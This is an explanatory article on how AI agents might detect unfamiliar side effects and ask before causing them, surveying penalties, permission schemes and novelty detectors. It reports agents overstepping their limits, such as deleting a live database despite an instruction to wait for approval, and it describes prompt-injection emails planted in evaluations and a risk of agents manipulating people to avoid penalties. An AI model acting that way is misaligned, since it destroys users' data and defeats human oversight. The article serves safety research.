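# Deciding which unfamiliar side effects an AI agent should ask about before causing them

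## What does it mean to ask before causing a side effect?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or, in a robot, moving objects. Almost any such task changes more than the person who assigned it had in mind. People approve some of these extra changes in advance and forbid others, but they never think to mention most of them. Researchers who study this problem want an agent to notice when a step would cause a change that nobody has approved or forbidden, and to ask a person first if the change matters enough.

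Suppose a research group shares a server with a nearly full disk, and one member tells an agent to free 200 gigabytes. The agent finds a colleague's 240-gigabyte folder of cached results. Deleting it would take seconds and complete the task. A program can in principle recompute the results, but nothing in the folder shows whether that would take ten minutes or three weeks.

Deleting the cache would be a *side effect*, which is a change that an agent causes while doing a task and that is not itself the goal. The deletion counts as a side effect even though it is a means to the goal, because nobody wanted the results gone. An *approved effect* is one that the responsible person has permitted, either directly or through a rule such as "temporary files older than thirty days can be deleted". An *unfamiliar effect* is one that matches nothing the agent knows to be approved or forbidden, such as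 the loss of the colleague's cache. *Escalation* means pausing before the action and passing the decision to an *approver*, a person or automated system with the authority to allow or refuse it.

The approver need not be the person who set the task. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents under reduced supervision, gives the example of a shared calendar, where access does not include the authority to cancel someone else's meeting. Similarly, having an account that can delete the cache does not make someone the right person to approve the deletion. The right person is probably the colleague, or whoever runs the server. Not every remark from a user is permission, either. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests whether each change an agent made was "covered by a mandate that was live when it happened". Under that test, an agent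 that rewrites slow code has exceeded its mandate if the developer only asked why the code was slow.

Deletion is the most obvious side effect, but there are others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists examples such as spending money, sending emails, widening access to data and handing work to another agent. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, includes less noticeable ones, such as reorganising a user's folders or turning off autosave.

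A correct result can hide harmful side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that appends one file to another and is safe to run more than once. The merged file was correct, but the agent had made the script safe to rerun by emptying the other file, which the user had never asked it to touch. Across 150 such tasks, leading agents completed 95% correctly on average, but only 37% without the harm in question. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers built the benchmark from tasks in which an earlier agent had already caused the harm. But they show that a correct result is poor evidence that the agent caused no harm, even for agents stronger than those used to find the tasks.

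### Free, forbidden and unknown

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the world that an agent might change, such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a box, into three sets. The agent knows it may change *free* features and must leave *locked* features alone, and the rest are *unknown*. On the server, suppose the user's own temporary files (80 gigabytes) are free, the nightly backups are locked, and the colleague's cache is unknown.

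If an agent cannot ask about unknown side effects, the cautious rule is to treat them all as forbidden. On the server, the agent could then recover only 80 of the 200 gigabytes and would have to give up. If the user also owned an old archive, the agent could compress it to save another 130 gigabytes, which would take nine hours. The agent would then succeed, but the user might be annoyed to learn that the colleague would have been happy to let it delete the cache.

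Zhang and colleagues name both problems: a plan that leaves every unknown alone may not exist, and one that does exist may be needlessly costly. Their later paper takes up the worse of the two. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, imagine a robot that must turn off a switch across a building. Every route dirties a carpet, or moves a box and opens a door, and the robot does not know whether any of this is allowed. It could stay where it is, which is perfectly safe and perfectly useless. So the researchers have it ask questions until it either finds a plan it knows to be safe or proves that there is none. (Choosing which unknowns to ask about, when questions are limited, is a planning problem in its own right.)

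The opposite rule, treating every unknown side effect as acceptable, lets the agent finish the task but is unsafe. People rarely list the things they take for granted, so their silence is a bad guide to what they will tolerate. More generally, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that side effects will tend to be bad on average, because they disturb a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want, as with the cache that somebody put on the disk.

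There are many examples of coding agents causing harmful side effects. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those 207, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Among those that showed whether the victim could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data. Because people post about accidents and not about uneventful sessions, these figures don't show how often such accidents happen, but they do give an idea of how severe the harm is when one occurs.

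Causing a forbidden side effect is a different problem from failing to recognize an unfamiliar one. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The entrepreneur testing the agent had explicitly told it not to proceed without human approval. Because the agent had this rule and broke it, being better at recognizing unfamiliar effects would not have saved the data.

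### From penalising change to asking about it

The modern form of the problem goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because an objective that mentions only one aspect of the world implicitly gives no weight to the others. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the world contains too many things like the vase for any designer to think of them all.

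An early proposal was to penalise change in general. But an agent that loses reward whenever the world differs from its starting state will also resist changes made by other people. On a shared server, it would have reason to remove the files that colleagues saved that morning. A better version compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define, because an agent that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box would drop it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented the problem as a small test environment modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The goal was still to find a general heuristic, so that designers would not have to list every constraint.

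Penalties of this sort measure how much changes, regardless of whether anyone minds, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everybody likes. Their paper also has the beginnings of another approach in its separate discussion of supervision. An office-cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside a stray phone, which might belong to someone. It can check with the people in the office, but only occasionally. Asking before a side effect combines these two problems, because the agent must find the changes that might matter and then choose which of them to ask about, given how few questions people can answer.

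*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by seven properties, four of which are directly relevant to deciding which side effects an agent should ask about.

Severity runs from mild to safety-critical and determines how much harm a wrong guess does. Most of the interesting cases lie in between, like the self-driving car that soaks pedestrians by speeding through puddles. Reversibility determines whether the agent can act first and report afterwards. Saisubramanian and colleagues count an effect as reversible if anyone can undo it, so marks on a wall qualify even when the robot cannot repaint. That definition seems too broad for deciding when to ask, because the loss of the cache would count as reversible even though the colleague would need three weeks of computing to rebuild it. OpenAI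 draws a more useful line, preferring changes the agent can undo itself to changes the user would have to undo.

Avoidability is whether the agent can do the task another way without causing the side effect. If every road has puddles, the agent can't avoid splashing pedestrians, and someone has to decide whether the trip is worth it. If a dry road is nearly as good, the agent can take it without asking. Frequency matters because one answer about a recurring effect can set a standing rule that settles many later cases, while a rule about a rare effect would settle few, if any.

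### Three kinds of uncertainty

An agent might ask a question because it is unsure what the person meant, what an action will do, or whether a result it can foresee is acceptable. These reasons are easy to confuse, but only the last two concern side effects.

Uncertainty about what an instruction means is uncertainty about the user's goal. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file on it, and classes this as misunderstanding the task. The user of the server might likewise have meant a different disk. Asking which disk they meant would help with that, but it wouldn't settle whether to delete the cache. "Free 200 gigabytes on this disk" is a clear instruction, and an agent that understands it can still destroy a colleague's work while carrying it out. Evidence that agents can spot ambiguous instructions is therefore weak evidence that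 they will spot troublesome side effects.

Uncertainty about what an action will do is common even in ordinary computing. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine command that builds a program from its source code. If one of the program's components is malicious, the same command can silently read the user's private login key, and neither the agent nor a user looking at an approval prompt would see anything wrong. Carelessness can also cause harm, as in one of their reports, where an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, which that symbol stands for on the command line. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* covers an agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds and reportedly admitted afterwards that it had guessed, without understanding the command. An agent's explanation of its own past behaviour may be unreliable, but the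 deletion did happen. The hosting company later restored the data.

An agent can predict a side effect perfectly and still not know whether it is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues isolate this uncertainty by giving their robot a complete model of its surroundings. The robot knows that it will dirty the carpet by crossing it, but not whether the owner cares. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly describe a robot that can see the scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that scratches are undesirable. The server agent also knows that the command will remove the folder, but it doesn't know whether that is acceptable.

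These two kinds of doubt need different remedies. When an agent cannot tell what a command will do, it can try the command on a copy or use a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of an action. Asking the user may help very little, since the user often knows no more than the agent does. When the agent doubts whether an effect is acceptable, further simulation does not help, because the agent is missing a preference or decision that a person has to supply.

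### Four steps, and two ways to get them wrong

Asking before acting takes four steps. First, the agent predicts the effects of an action, in this case that the clean-up command will remove 240 gigabytes belonging to another account. Second, it compares those effects with what people have approved, and here it finds neither permission nor prohibition. Third, it decides whether to ask, given the stakes, the alternatives and the nuisance of an interruption. Fourth, it puts the question to someone with the authority to answer, in terms that person can judge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that the prompt show the exact effect and the remaining alternatives, so "Run the clean-up command?" would not be enough. The prompt should also name the colleague's folder and mention the nine-hour route.

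A mistake early in this sequence is hard to repair later. If the agent fails to foresee that the folder will be removed, it has nothing to compare with the approvals and no reason to consider asking. The order matters for people as well. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) stresses the value of correcting misconceptions before an agent does something irrevocable. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's guidance on side effects as a set of considerations for the model to balance against finishing the task quickly and well, and acknowledges that OpenAI's released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

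Any check that decides which actions to flag can fail in two ways. Its *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it flags or blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are unacceptable, and a check flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Its miss rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and its false-alarm rate is 9 in 90, or 10%. A check can easily bring its miss rate to 0% by flagging every action, or its false-alarm rate to 0% by flagging none.

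Both rates also leave out how rare the bad actions are, which the person answering the questions will notice at once. In the example, the approver sees 17 questions, and 8 of them concern a real problem. If only 10 actions in 1,000 were unacceptable, the same check would still catch 8, but it would also flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones. The approver would then face 107 questions, of which only about one in thirteen was worth asking. That is likely to cause approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests.

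## How does an agent know which effects have been approved?

To notice that an effect is unfamiliar, an agent needs a record of what people have approved, in a form it can compare with the effects it predicts. The record could be a list of permitted changes, a limit on how much may change, or a set of rules about commands. Each of these leaves out some things people care about, and the agent will fail to ask about those things.

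### A list of permitted changes

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed whitelisting, which penalises an agent for every change except those on a short approved list. The agent learns the list from examples, such as videos of acceptable behaviour.

In the vase example, the box-moving robot divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each object belongs to each class it knows. Before it moves, it might rate the object in its path as 90% likely to be a vase and 10% likely to be shards. If it drives straight ahead and looks again, the estimates might be 5% and 95%, a shift of 85 percentage points from "vase" to "shards". That change is not on the list of approved changes, so the robot receives a penalty proportional to the 85 points. If the list includes "dirty floor to clean floor", the robot can mop on its way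 without a penalty. A robot that foresees the penalty for breaking the vase will go round it, even though nobody mentioned vases. Each entry on the list applies in only one direction, so permission to turn shards into a vase does not cover the reverse.

Turner tested the idea in 100 simulated grid worlds of at most five squares by five, where agents earned reward only for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent broke almost none. But the whitelisting agent failed to finish as many as 10 levels when its perception was noisiest. The simulation supplied the classes, so the test doesn't show that a robot could find the right ones in a real building.

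Turner suggests that if many of the agent's best plans would cause the same unlisted change, the agent could ask for permission to add that change to the list. He thinks the agent should be indifferent to the answer, because an agent that gains from a "yes" has a reason to manipulate the person it is asking.

A whitelist only detects changes that move an object from one class to another. Turner points out that the agent would receive no penalty for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, because the drive is still a hard drive afterwards. This gap is very large on a server, where almost everything of value is information. If an agent overwrote the colleague's cached results with zeros, the whitelist would detect no change, because the folder would still be a 240-gigabyte folder. The classes can also shift as the agent learns. If an agent that is not allowed to break up a tiled floor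 comes to represent the floor as a collection of separate tiles, removing them may no longer count as a change.

A more ambitious version does without named classes. It represents each object as a point in a learned space where similar objects should lie close together, and stores each approved change as a pair of points, a start and an end. For a new change from *z*₁ to *z*₂, the agent computes

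*d*(*z*₁, *z*_start) + *d*(*z*₂, *z*_end)

for every approved change, where *d* is the ordinary distance between two points, and takes the smallest result as its penalty. If wiping a dusty shelf is on the list, wiping a dusty table starts and ends nearby and costs little. Smashing the table starts nearby but ends a long way off. The weakness is that objects can be close together in the learned space and still differ in the way that matters. A folder that took ten minutes to compute looks much like one that took three weeks.

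### Changes that other people make

Turner's own main worry was what he called *clinginess*. The penalty applies no matter who breaks the vase, so the robot has a reason to stop a visitor who is about to knock it over. It might put every fragile object into protective storage before starting work. Earlier penalties on change had the same fault, and a list of approved changes does not fix it. In a comment on the post, the researcher Abram Demski called clinginess the most damning of the proposal's failures. He argued that adding a safeguard to a well-behaved agent should not make it behave badly, and that this one would give the agent a reason to suppress changes everywhere.

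Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the robot helps a little, because the robot can then ignore a visitor who was going to break the vase anyway. But people also react to what the robot does. Suppose it pushes the vase to the left, and a person who can now reach the vase decides to smash it. The vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is still penalized and still has a reason to keep people away from vases.

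In a follow-up post two weeks later, Turner worked out a finer comparison. At each step of its plan, the agent simulates both acting and not acting, allowing for how people would respond. It is penalized only for effects that its own step causes and that also occur in the final outcome. Without that last condition, a robot that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for breaking it. Under this comparison, the person who smashes the vase is now responsible for smashing it.

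This repair assumes that the agent can predict people perfectly, and even then it creates a new problem. If the agent isn't penalized for other people's actions, it can avoid the penalty by manipulating or threatening someone else into breaking the vase. Turner later called this scapegoating, and had come to doubt that any concise rule could prevent it without difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* offers another repair. It formally defines the incentive to interfere and removes it in deterministic worlds, where the same action always has the same result. But Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that the method's guarantees weaken when other agents are present.

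Clinginess should be less of a problem for an agent that asks about side effects than for one that is penalized for them. If the agent loses no reward when a colleague deletes her own files, it has no reason to stop her. It still has to know which changes are its own, but the simple comparison with doing nothing is often good enough for this, because the agent only needs to compare running one proposed command with not running it. If it attributes too many changes to itself, it will ask a needless question.

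### Measuring impact instead

An impact measure needs no list of approved changes, because it scores every action by how much the action changes. Schimpf and Fluri describe two well-known examples. *Relative reachability* measures how many situations an agent can no longer bring about after an action, compared with doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation* measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve some extra goals it has been given. Researchers designed both as penalties, but an agent could instead use either one to score an action before taking it, and ask if the score was above some threshold.

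Suppose a server holds four files, and the only thing that can change is whether each one exists. There are then 16 possible states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all 16, because it can delete any of the files later. If it deletes a file that it cannot restore, it can reach only the eight states without that file. It has lost half of the states, so with a threshold of a quarter, it would have to ask first. If it deletes a file that it can download again, it can still reach all 16 states, so it can go ahead without asking.

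A measure like this can catch damage that nobody anticipated. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using large simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough for it to avoid many side effects while still completing its task.

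However, the score in the server example is the same whether the agent deletes an old log or the only copy of somebody's thesis. Schimpf and Fluri similarly object that these methods do not distinguish good high-impact actions from bad ones. This matters less when the score triggers a question than when it serves as a penalty, because a person can approve a large but welcome change.

A harmful action with a low score is much worse, because the agent never asks about it. Suppose an agent makes a confidential salary file public for five minutes and then restores the setting. Anybody might have read the file, but unless the agent's model of the world tracks what people know, the action gets a low score, because the agent can still reach every state it could before and is no worse at achieving its extra goals. A threshold low enough to catch this would also flag many harmless actions. The agent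 also has to learn its estimates by exploring, as Schimpf and Fluri point out, so its scores would be least reliable on a server it had never used.

Asking whether an effect is necessary doesn't help either. Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact "unnecessary for achieving its objective". That definition works for the vase, because the robot can go round it. But under it, deleting the cache would not count as a side effect if that were the only way to free the space.

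### How much should one permission cover?

Coding agents commonly work from rules about commands, and someone has to decide how broad to make them. On the server, the user could write "may delete files", but that covers the cache and the nightly backups as well as the 80 gigabytes of temporary files, so the agent would have no reason to ask before deleting any of them. The user could instead require approval for every file. With 20,000 temporary files, that would mean 20,000 questions, and the user would soon look for a way to stop them.

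Many people seem to choose the broad rule. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users write rules that allow certain shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule as of June 2026. The company reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. These two permissions are practically the same, since one line of Python can delete any folder that the user can.

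The 5% and 43% may be shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect permitted anything. If they are shares of rule writers, about half of rule writers had, or roughly a quarter of all users. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

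Anthropic published these figures while arguing for an automated check in place of prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people's rules were too loose. Still, someone who allows Python probably wants to run tests without interruptions and isn't thinking about everything else Python can do. When the automated check is on, Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code and sends the commands it covers to the check, which can also be wrong about what the user has approved.

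A command's name describes its effects poorly, so some recent designs base permissions on whether anyone can undo an effect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has the system hold reversible changes in a buffer, where it can still cancel them, and send irreversible ones, such as emails and deletions from remote storage it doesn't control, through a separate process. *L3M* (2026) uses four levels, from read-only to irreversible, and rates each tool by the least reversible effect it can have. One level, which would suit the salary file, is for effects where the system can restore the agent's own state but outsiders may already have noticed. The policy in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) bars an agent from taking any action in the most severe class without explicit authorisation.

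A rule such as "ask before anything irreversible" is short, and it would make the agent ask before deleting the cache. But the agent still wouldn't know which reversible changes people would mind. The rule can also interfere with the task. An agent could make the deletion reversible by keeping a copy of the cache on the same disk, but that would free no space.

### Permissions written for one task

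A language model can instead write new, narrow rules for each task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes one such system, Conseca. It uses the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as usernames and the names of files and folders, to write a policy that lists which commands the agent may use, with what arguments, and why. For a request to organise files, the policy might allow deletion only for paths that match the pattern "/tmp/.*", which is meant to cover the contents of the temporary folder. An ordinary program that uses no language model then checks every command against the policy, so hidden instructions in an email cannot influence the check.

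In a trial with 20 filing and email tasks, an agent using Conseca completed 12.0 on average, compared with 14.0 for an agent with no policy. The average was 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and zero under one that forbade all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These results are encouraging, but the safety evidence comes from a single planted email, and the researchers made up the tasks themselves.

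Rules that match text can also allow actions they were meant to block. The path "/tmp/../home/colleague/cache" fits the pattern above, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads out of the temporary folder and into the colleague's cache. To prevent this, a checker has to work out where a path leads before comparing it with the rule. Conseca also checks each command separately, so it can miss a series of permitted steps that together do something the user would forbid.

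When Conseca refuses a command, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for another way. The prototype never asks the user to make an exception. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that does have a place for this question. Again a language model writes a policy for the task, and the system blocks any action that no rule allows. The model can propose a new policy as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ is the proposed policy, a program tests whether

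*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the current policy already allows everything the new one would. If so, the new policy takes effect at once. If it would allow even one extra action, it needs approval.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that recipient, which needs no approval. But one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model into proposing a rule that allows sending email,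 the program detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

This seems a sensible time to ask, because the agent asks only when its permissions are about to grow. It also asks rarely, since only 6% of policy updates in the tests were expansions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver in that test accepted every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

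These results concern attacks, though, and an attacker usually wants something that has little to do with the user's task, but deleting the cache is an effective way to do what the user asked. A model that writes a policy for "free 200 gigabytes" might well allow deletion anywhere on the disk, in which case the agent would not ask before deleting the cache. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and the same must be true of accidents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also finds that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies.

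A generated policy is also a model's guess about what the user would approve, rather than a record of what anybody has approved. Both systems can show the user the policy before work begins, which turns the guess into an approval, but only if the user notices that one of the rules gives the agent access to a colleague's folder.

### Permissions with conditions

People often give permission with conditions attached. Zhang and colleagues briefly consider *revertible* doors, which the robot may open as long as it has closed them by the time it finishes. They also imagine an owner who lets the robot leave interior doors open if the exterior doors stay closed. Conditions like these let people permit more than they could with a plain yes or no. An owner who would not want a door left open may be happy for the robot to go through it. If the robot knows that it may open a door but not whether it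 may leave it open, it can take one extra step and close the door.

The record of approvals becomes much larger when approvals have conditions. Ten doors need ten plain permissions, but they can be open or closed in 1,024 combinations, and an owner could in principle object to any combination. The robot and the owner also have to mean the same thing by "open". Turner raised this problem in the comments on his post, asking about a door that is unlocked but closed, or slightly ajar. In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a suitable list of features and that the person understands it.

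A condition on the final state of a task does not prevent harm along the way. Zhang et al. worry, for example, that a cat could escape through an open door, and closing the door afterwards won't bring it back. Similarly, the colleague might let the agent move her cache to another disk as long as it is back by morning, and then find that her overnight job failed because the files were missing. "You may move the cache when no job is using it" would be a better permission, but the agent can rely on it only if it can find out whether a job is using the cache. If it can't, it should ask.

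## How can an agent detect that an outcome is new?

No list of approvals covers everything an agent might do, so at some point the agent has to judge whether an effect resembles those it already knows. The usual method is *out-of-distribution detection*, in which the agent scores how much a case differs from the known examples and treats it as new if the score is above a threshold.

Setting the threshold is the easier part. Suppose the server agent has a record of 99 clean-up commands that nobody minded and can score each for unfamiliarity. If it sets the threshold at the 95th-lowest score, a new command of the same sort has at most a 5% chance of scoring higher. In general, with *N* known examples and a tolerated false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(*N* + 1)⌉-th lowest score. This technique, called *conformal prediction*, works for any score as long as the new case comes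 from the same source as the old ones.

But the 5% guarantee only limits false alarms. The agent chose its threshold without any examples of harmful commands, so it can't estimate how many of them would score below the threshold. Even a useless score, such as the command's length, would come with the same guarantee.

### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

The simplest scores measure distance in a learned space, as in Turner's whitelist without named classes. A new case gets a high score if it lies far from every known example. A similar method measures density, the number of known examples near the new case.

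Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data are plentiful, the models end up making the same predictions. Where there are few examples, they guess, and their guesses differ. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measure this disagreement among *K* models as

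*u* = *H*(average of the *K* predictions) − average of *H*(each prediction),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose two models predict whether a script will delete a folder. If one is certain that it will and the other is certain that it won't, their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so *u* is 1. If both models predict 50–50 because the script decides at random, both terms equal 1 and *u* is 0. The subtraction therefore separates ignorance, which more data could cure, from randomness, which it could not.

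The remaining approach uses prediction error. In random network distillation, for example, researchers train one neural network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network imitates the fixed one well only on examples like those in training, so a large error suggests that a case is new.

These scores can raise too many false alarms or miss real problems. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 400 short recordings of robot arms folding a towel or putting a cup on a rack. A good monitor should raise an alarm if an obstacle stays in the robot's path, but not if somebody leaves clutter elsewhere on the table or briefly passes a hand or towel through the scene. A distance score caught 99% of the obstructions, but it raised false alarms for 78% of the clutter and 90% of the passing hands and towels. A score based on prediction error raised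 false alarms for 8% of the clutter and 20% of the passing hands and towels, but it caught only 32% of the obstructions.

The researchers' own monitor caught 97%, with false-alarm rates of 4% and 7%. It predicts how the scene should change, then counts only unexplained changes that lie in the robot's path and persist. Much of the improvement came from deciding which changes were relevant, not from measuring novelty better. However, the recordings show things that happen *to* a robot, and the monitor filters out changes explained by the robot's own motion, which a side-effect detector would have to keep.

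### New situations and new outcomes

An agent can apply any of these scores to its situation or to the result it expects, and the two scores can differ. *Input novelty* is how much the agent's situation or instruction differs from earlier ones, while *outcome novelty* is how much the expected result differs from results already seen or approved.

| | Familiar outcome | New outcome |
|---|---|---|
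| **Familiar input** | The agent runs its weekly clean-up script, which deletes the user's old temporary files. | The agent runs the same script, which somebody has since edited so that it also deletes source code. |
| **New input** | On a server it has never used, the agent deletes the user's old temporary files. | On that new server, the agent frees space by turning off the nightly backups. |

A detector that looks only at inputs gets two of these cases wrong, flagging the harmless clean-up on the new server and letting through the edited script. Many existing monitors work this way, including the novelty score in ThriftyDAgger, a method for robots that ask people for help. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in robot monitors that examine only the current camera image or the controller's internal signals. Everything can look normal until the robot starts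 a bad movement, and two movements from the same position can lead to very different results.

### Scoring an outcome before it happens

An agent with a world model can test whether an outcome is new before causing it. The agent predicts the result of a proposed action and scores how unfamiliar that result is. It also has to score how reliable the prediction is, because a world model can predict a familiar result for an action unlike any in its training data.

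Seo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that must stay out of a certain region. Their world model's training data had no examples of a car entering the region. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A detector that scored only the predicted result would have found nothing unusual. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary clean-up scripts might predict that an unknown script will delete a few temporary files, because every script in its training data did.

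Their system, UNISafe, therefore uses two tests. A classifier *ℓ*(*z*), trained on examples that people have labelled as safe or failed, gives a positive value if the predicted state *z* looks safe and a negative one if it looks like a failure. The ensemble gives the disagreement *u*, with a threshold *ε* set by conformal prediction. The combined score is

min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)},

where *κ* is a positive constant. It is negative if the predicted state looks like a known failure or if the models disagree too much. UNISafe also looks further ahead, estimating whether the robot could still avoid a negative score after the proposed action if it did its best from then on. If not, UNISafe replaces the action with the safest one it can find.

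Seo and colleagues first tested the car with training data that contained no failures, so the system had to recognise danger from unfamiliarity alone. With the ensemble score, it correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A density score identified only 56% of unsafe states when it covered just the predicted state, and 87% when it also included the action, which confirms that scoring the outcome alone is not enough.

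The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. Raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the system recognised from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share by only one percentage point, while the share of safe states the system accepted fell to 85%.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. A filter that detected only known failures reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. But UNISafe overrode about 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the simpler filter. It can intervene this often because it substitutes another action without consulting anyone. If it had asked a person each time, they would have had to answer questions about more than a third of the arm's actions.

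ReAP estimates risk directly instead of scoring novelty. Liu and colleagues first train a detector on camera images from successful and failed attempts at a task. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful attempt and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. They then freeze the detector and train a predictor to estimate, from the current image and the robot's next few movements, how the detector will represent the scene afterwards. The detector's final layer converts that prediction into a risk. The system raises an alarm if the current or predicted risk crosses a threshold calibrated on successful attempts.

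In four simulated settings, ReAP's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful attempts) was 80%, while the detector alone averaged 78%. Prediction made little difference to accuracy, but it led to earlier alarms. The first alarm in a failed attempt came on average 40% of the way through, compared with 49% for the detector alone, counting a missed failure as 100%. On a real robot, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Prediction added about 14 milliseconds to each decision.

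The predictor uses the proposed action. When the researchers swapped in movements from another attempt at the same task, its balanced accuracy in one simulated setting fell from 76% to 67%. When they retrained it without movement information, its accuracy fell to 60%.

Still, these results are about failing at a task, which is different from causing an unwanted side effect. A robot that folds the cloth and knocks over a vase has succeeded at its task, so ReAP's training would assign the broken vase a risk of zero. Somebody would have to label attempts by their side effects too, and the detector could then recognise only the labelled kinds of harm. UNISafe's test for disagreement at least gives the robot a reason to stop when no labelled case resembles the current one.

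### Errors that arrive too late

An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, built robots that do this continuously. A world model predicts the next 15 steps, and the system later computes the average error. It treats an error more than three standard deviations from the recent mean as a change. When the researchers moved a model car's controller from simulation to a real car, the error surged immediately and the system began retraining the controller.

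They then put socks on the rear wheels to make them slip. The car's reward fell by about 20%, but the average error in predicting its state barely changed. Predictions of how fast the car was turning became much worse, but averaging over all the measurements hid this. An average can easily hide a side effect in the same way, since the side effect may alter one detail while everything else goes as expected.

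A more basic problem is that the agent can measure prediction error only after the outcome has occurred. If a clean-up command unexpectedly deleted the colleague's folder, the error would be large, but the folder would already be gone. At best, the agent would have a reason to ask before its next action.

### Can language models predict the effects of an action?

For agents that use computers, the world model is often a language model that predicts in words what an action will do. *SeerGuard* (2026) uses such predictions to check the actions of agents that operate a phone. *SafePred* (2026), which does the same for agents that operate a computer, reports that these guardrails are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the safety policy they are given.

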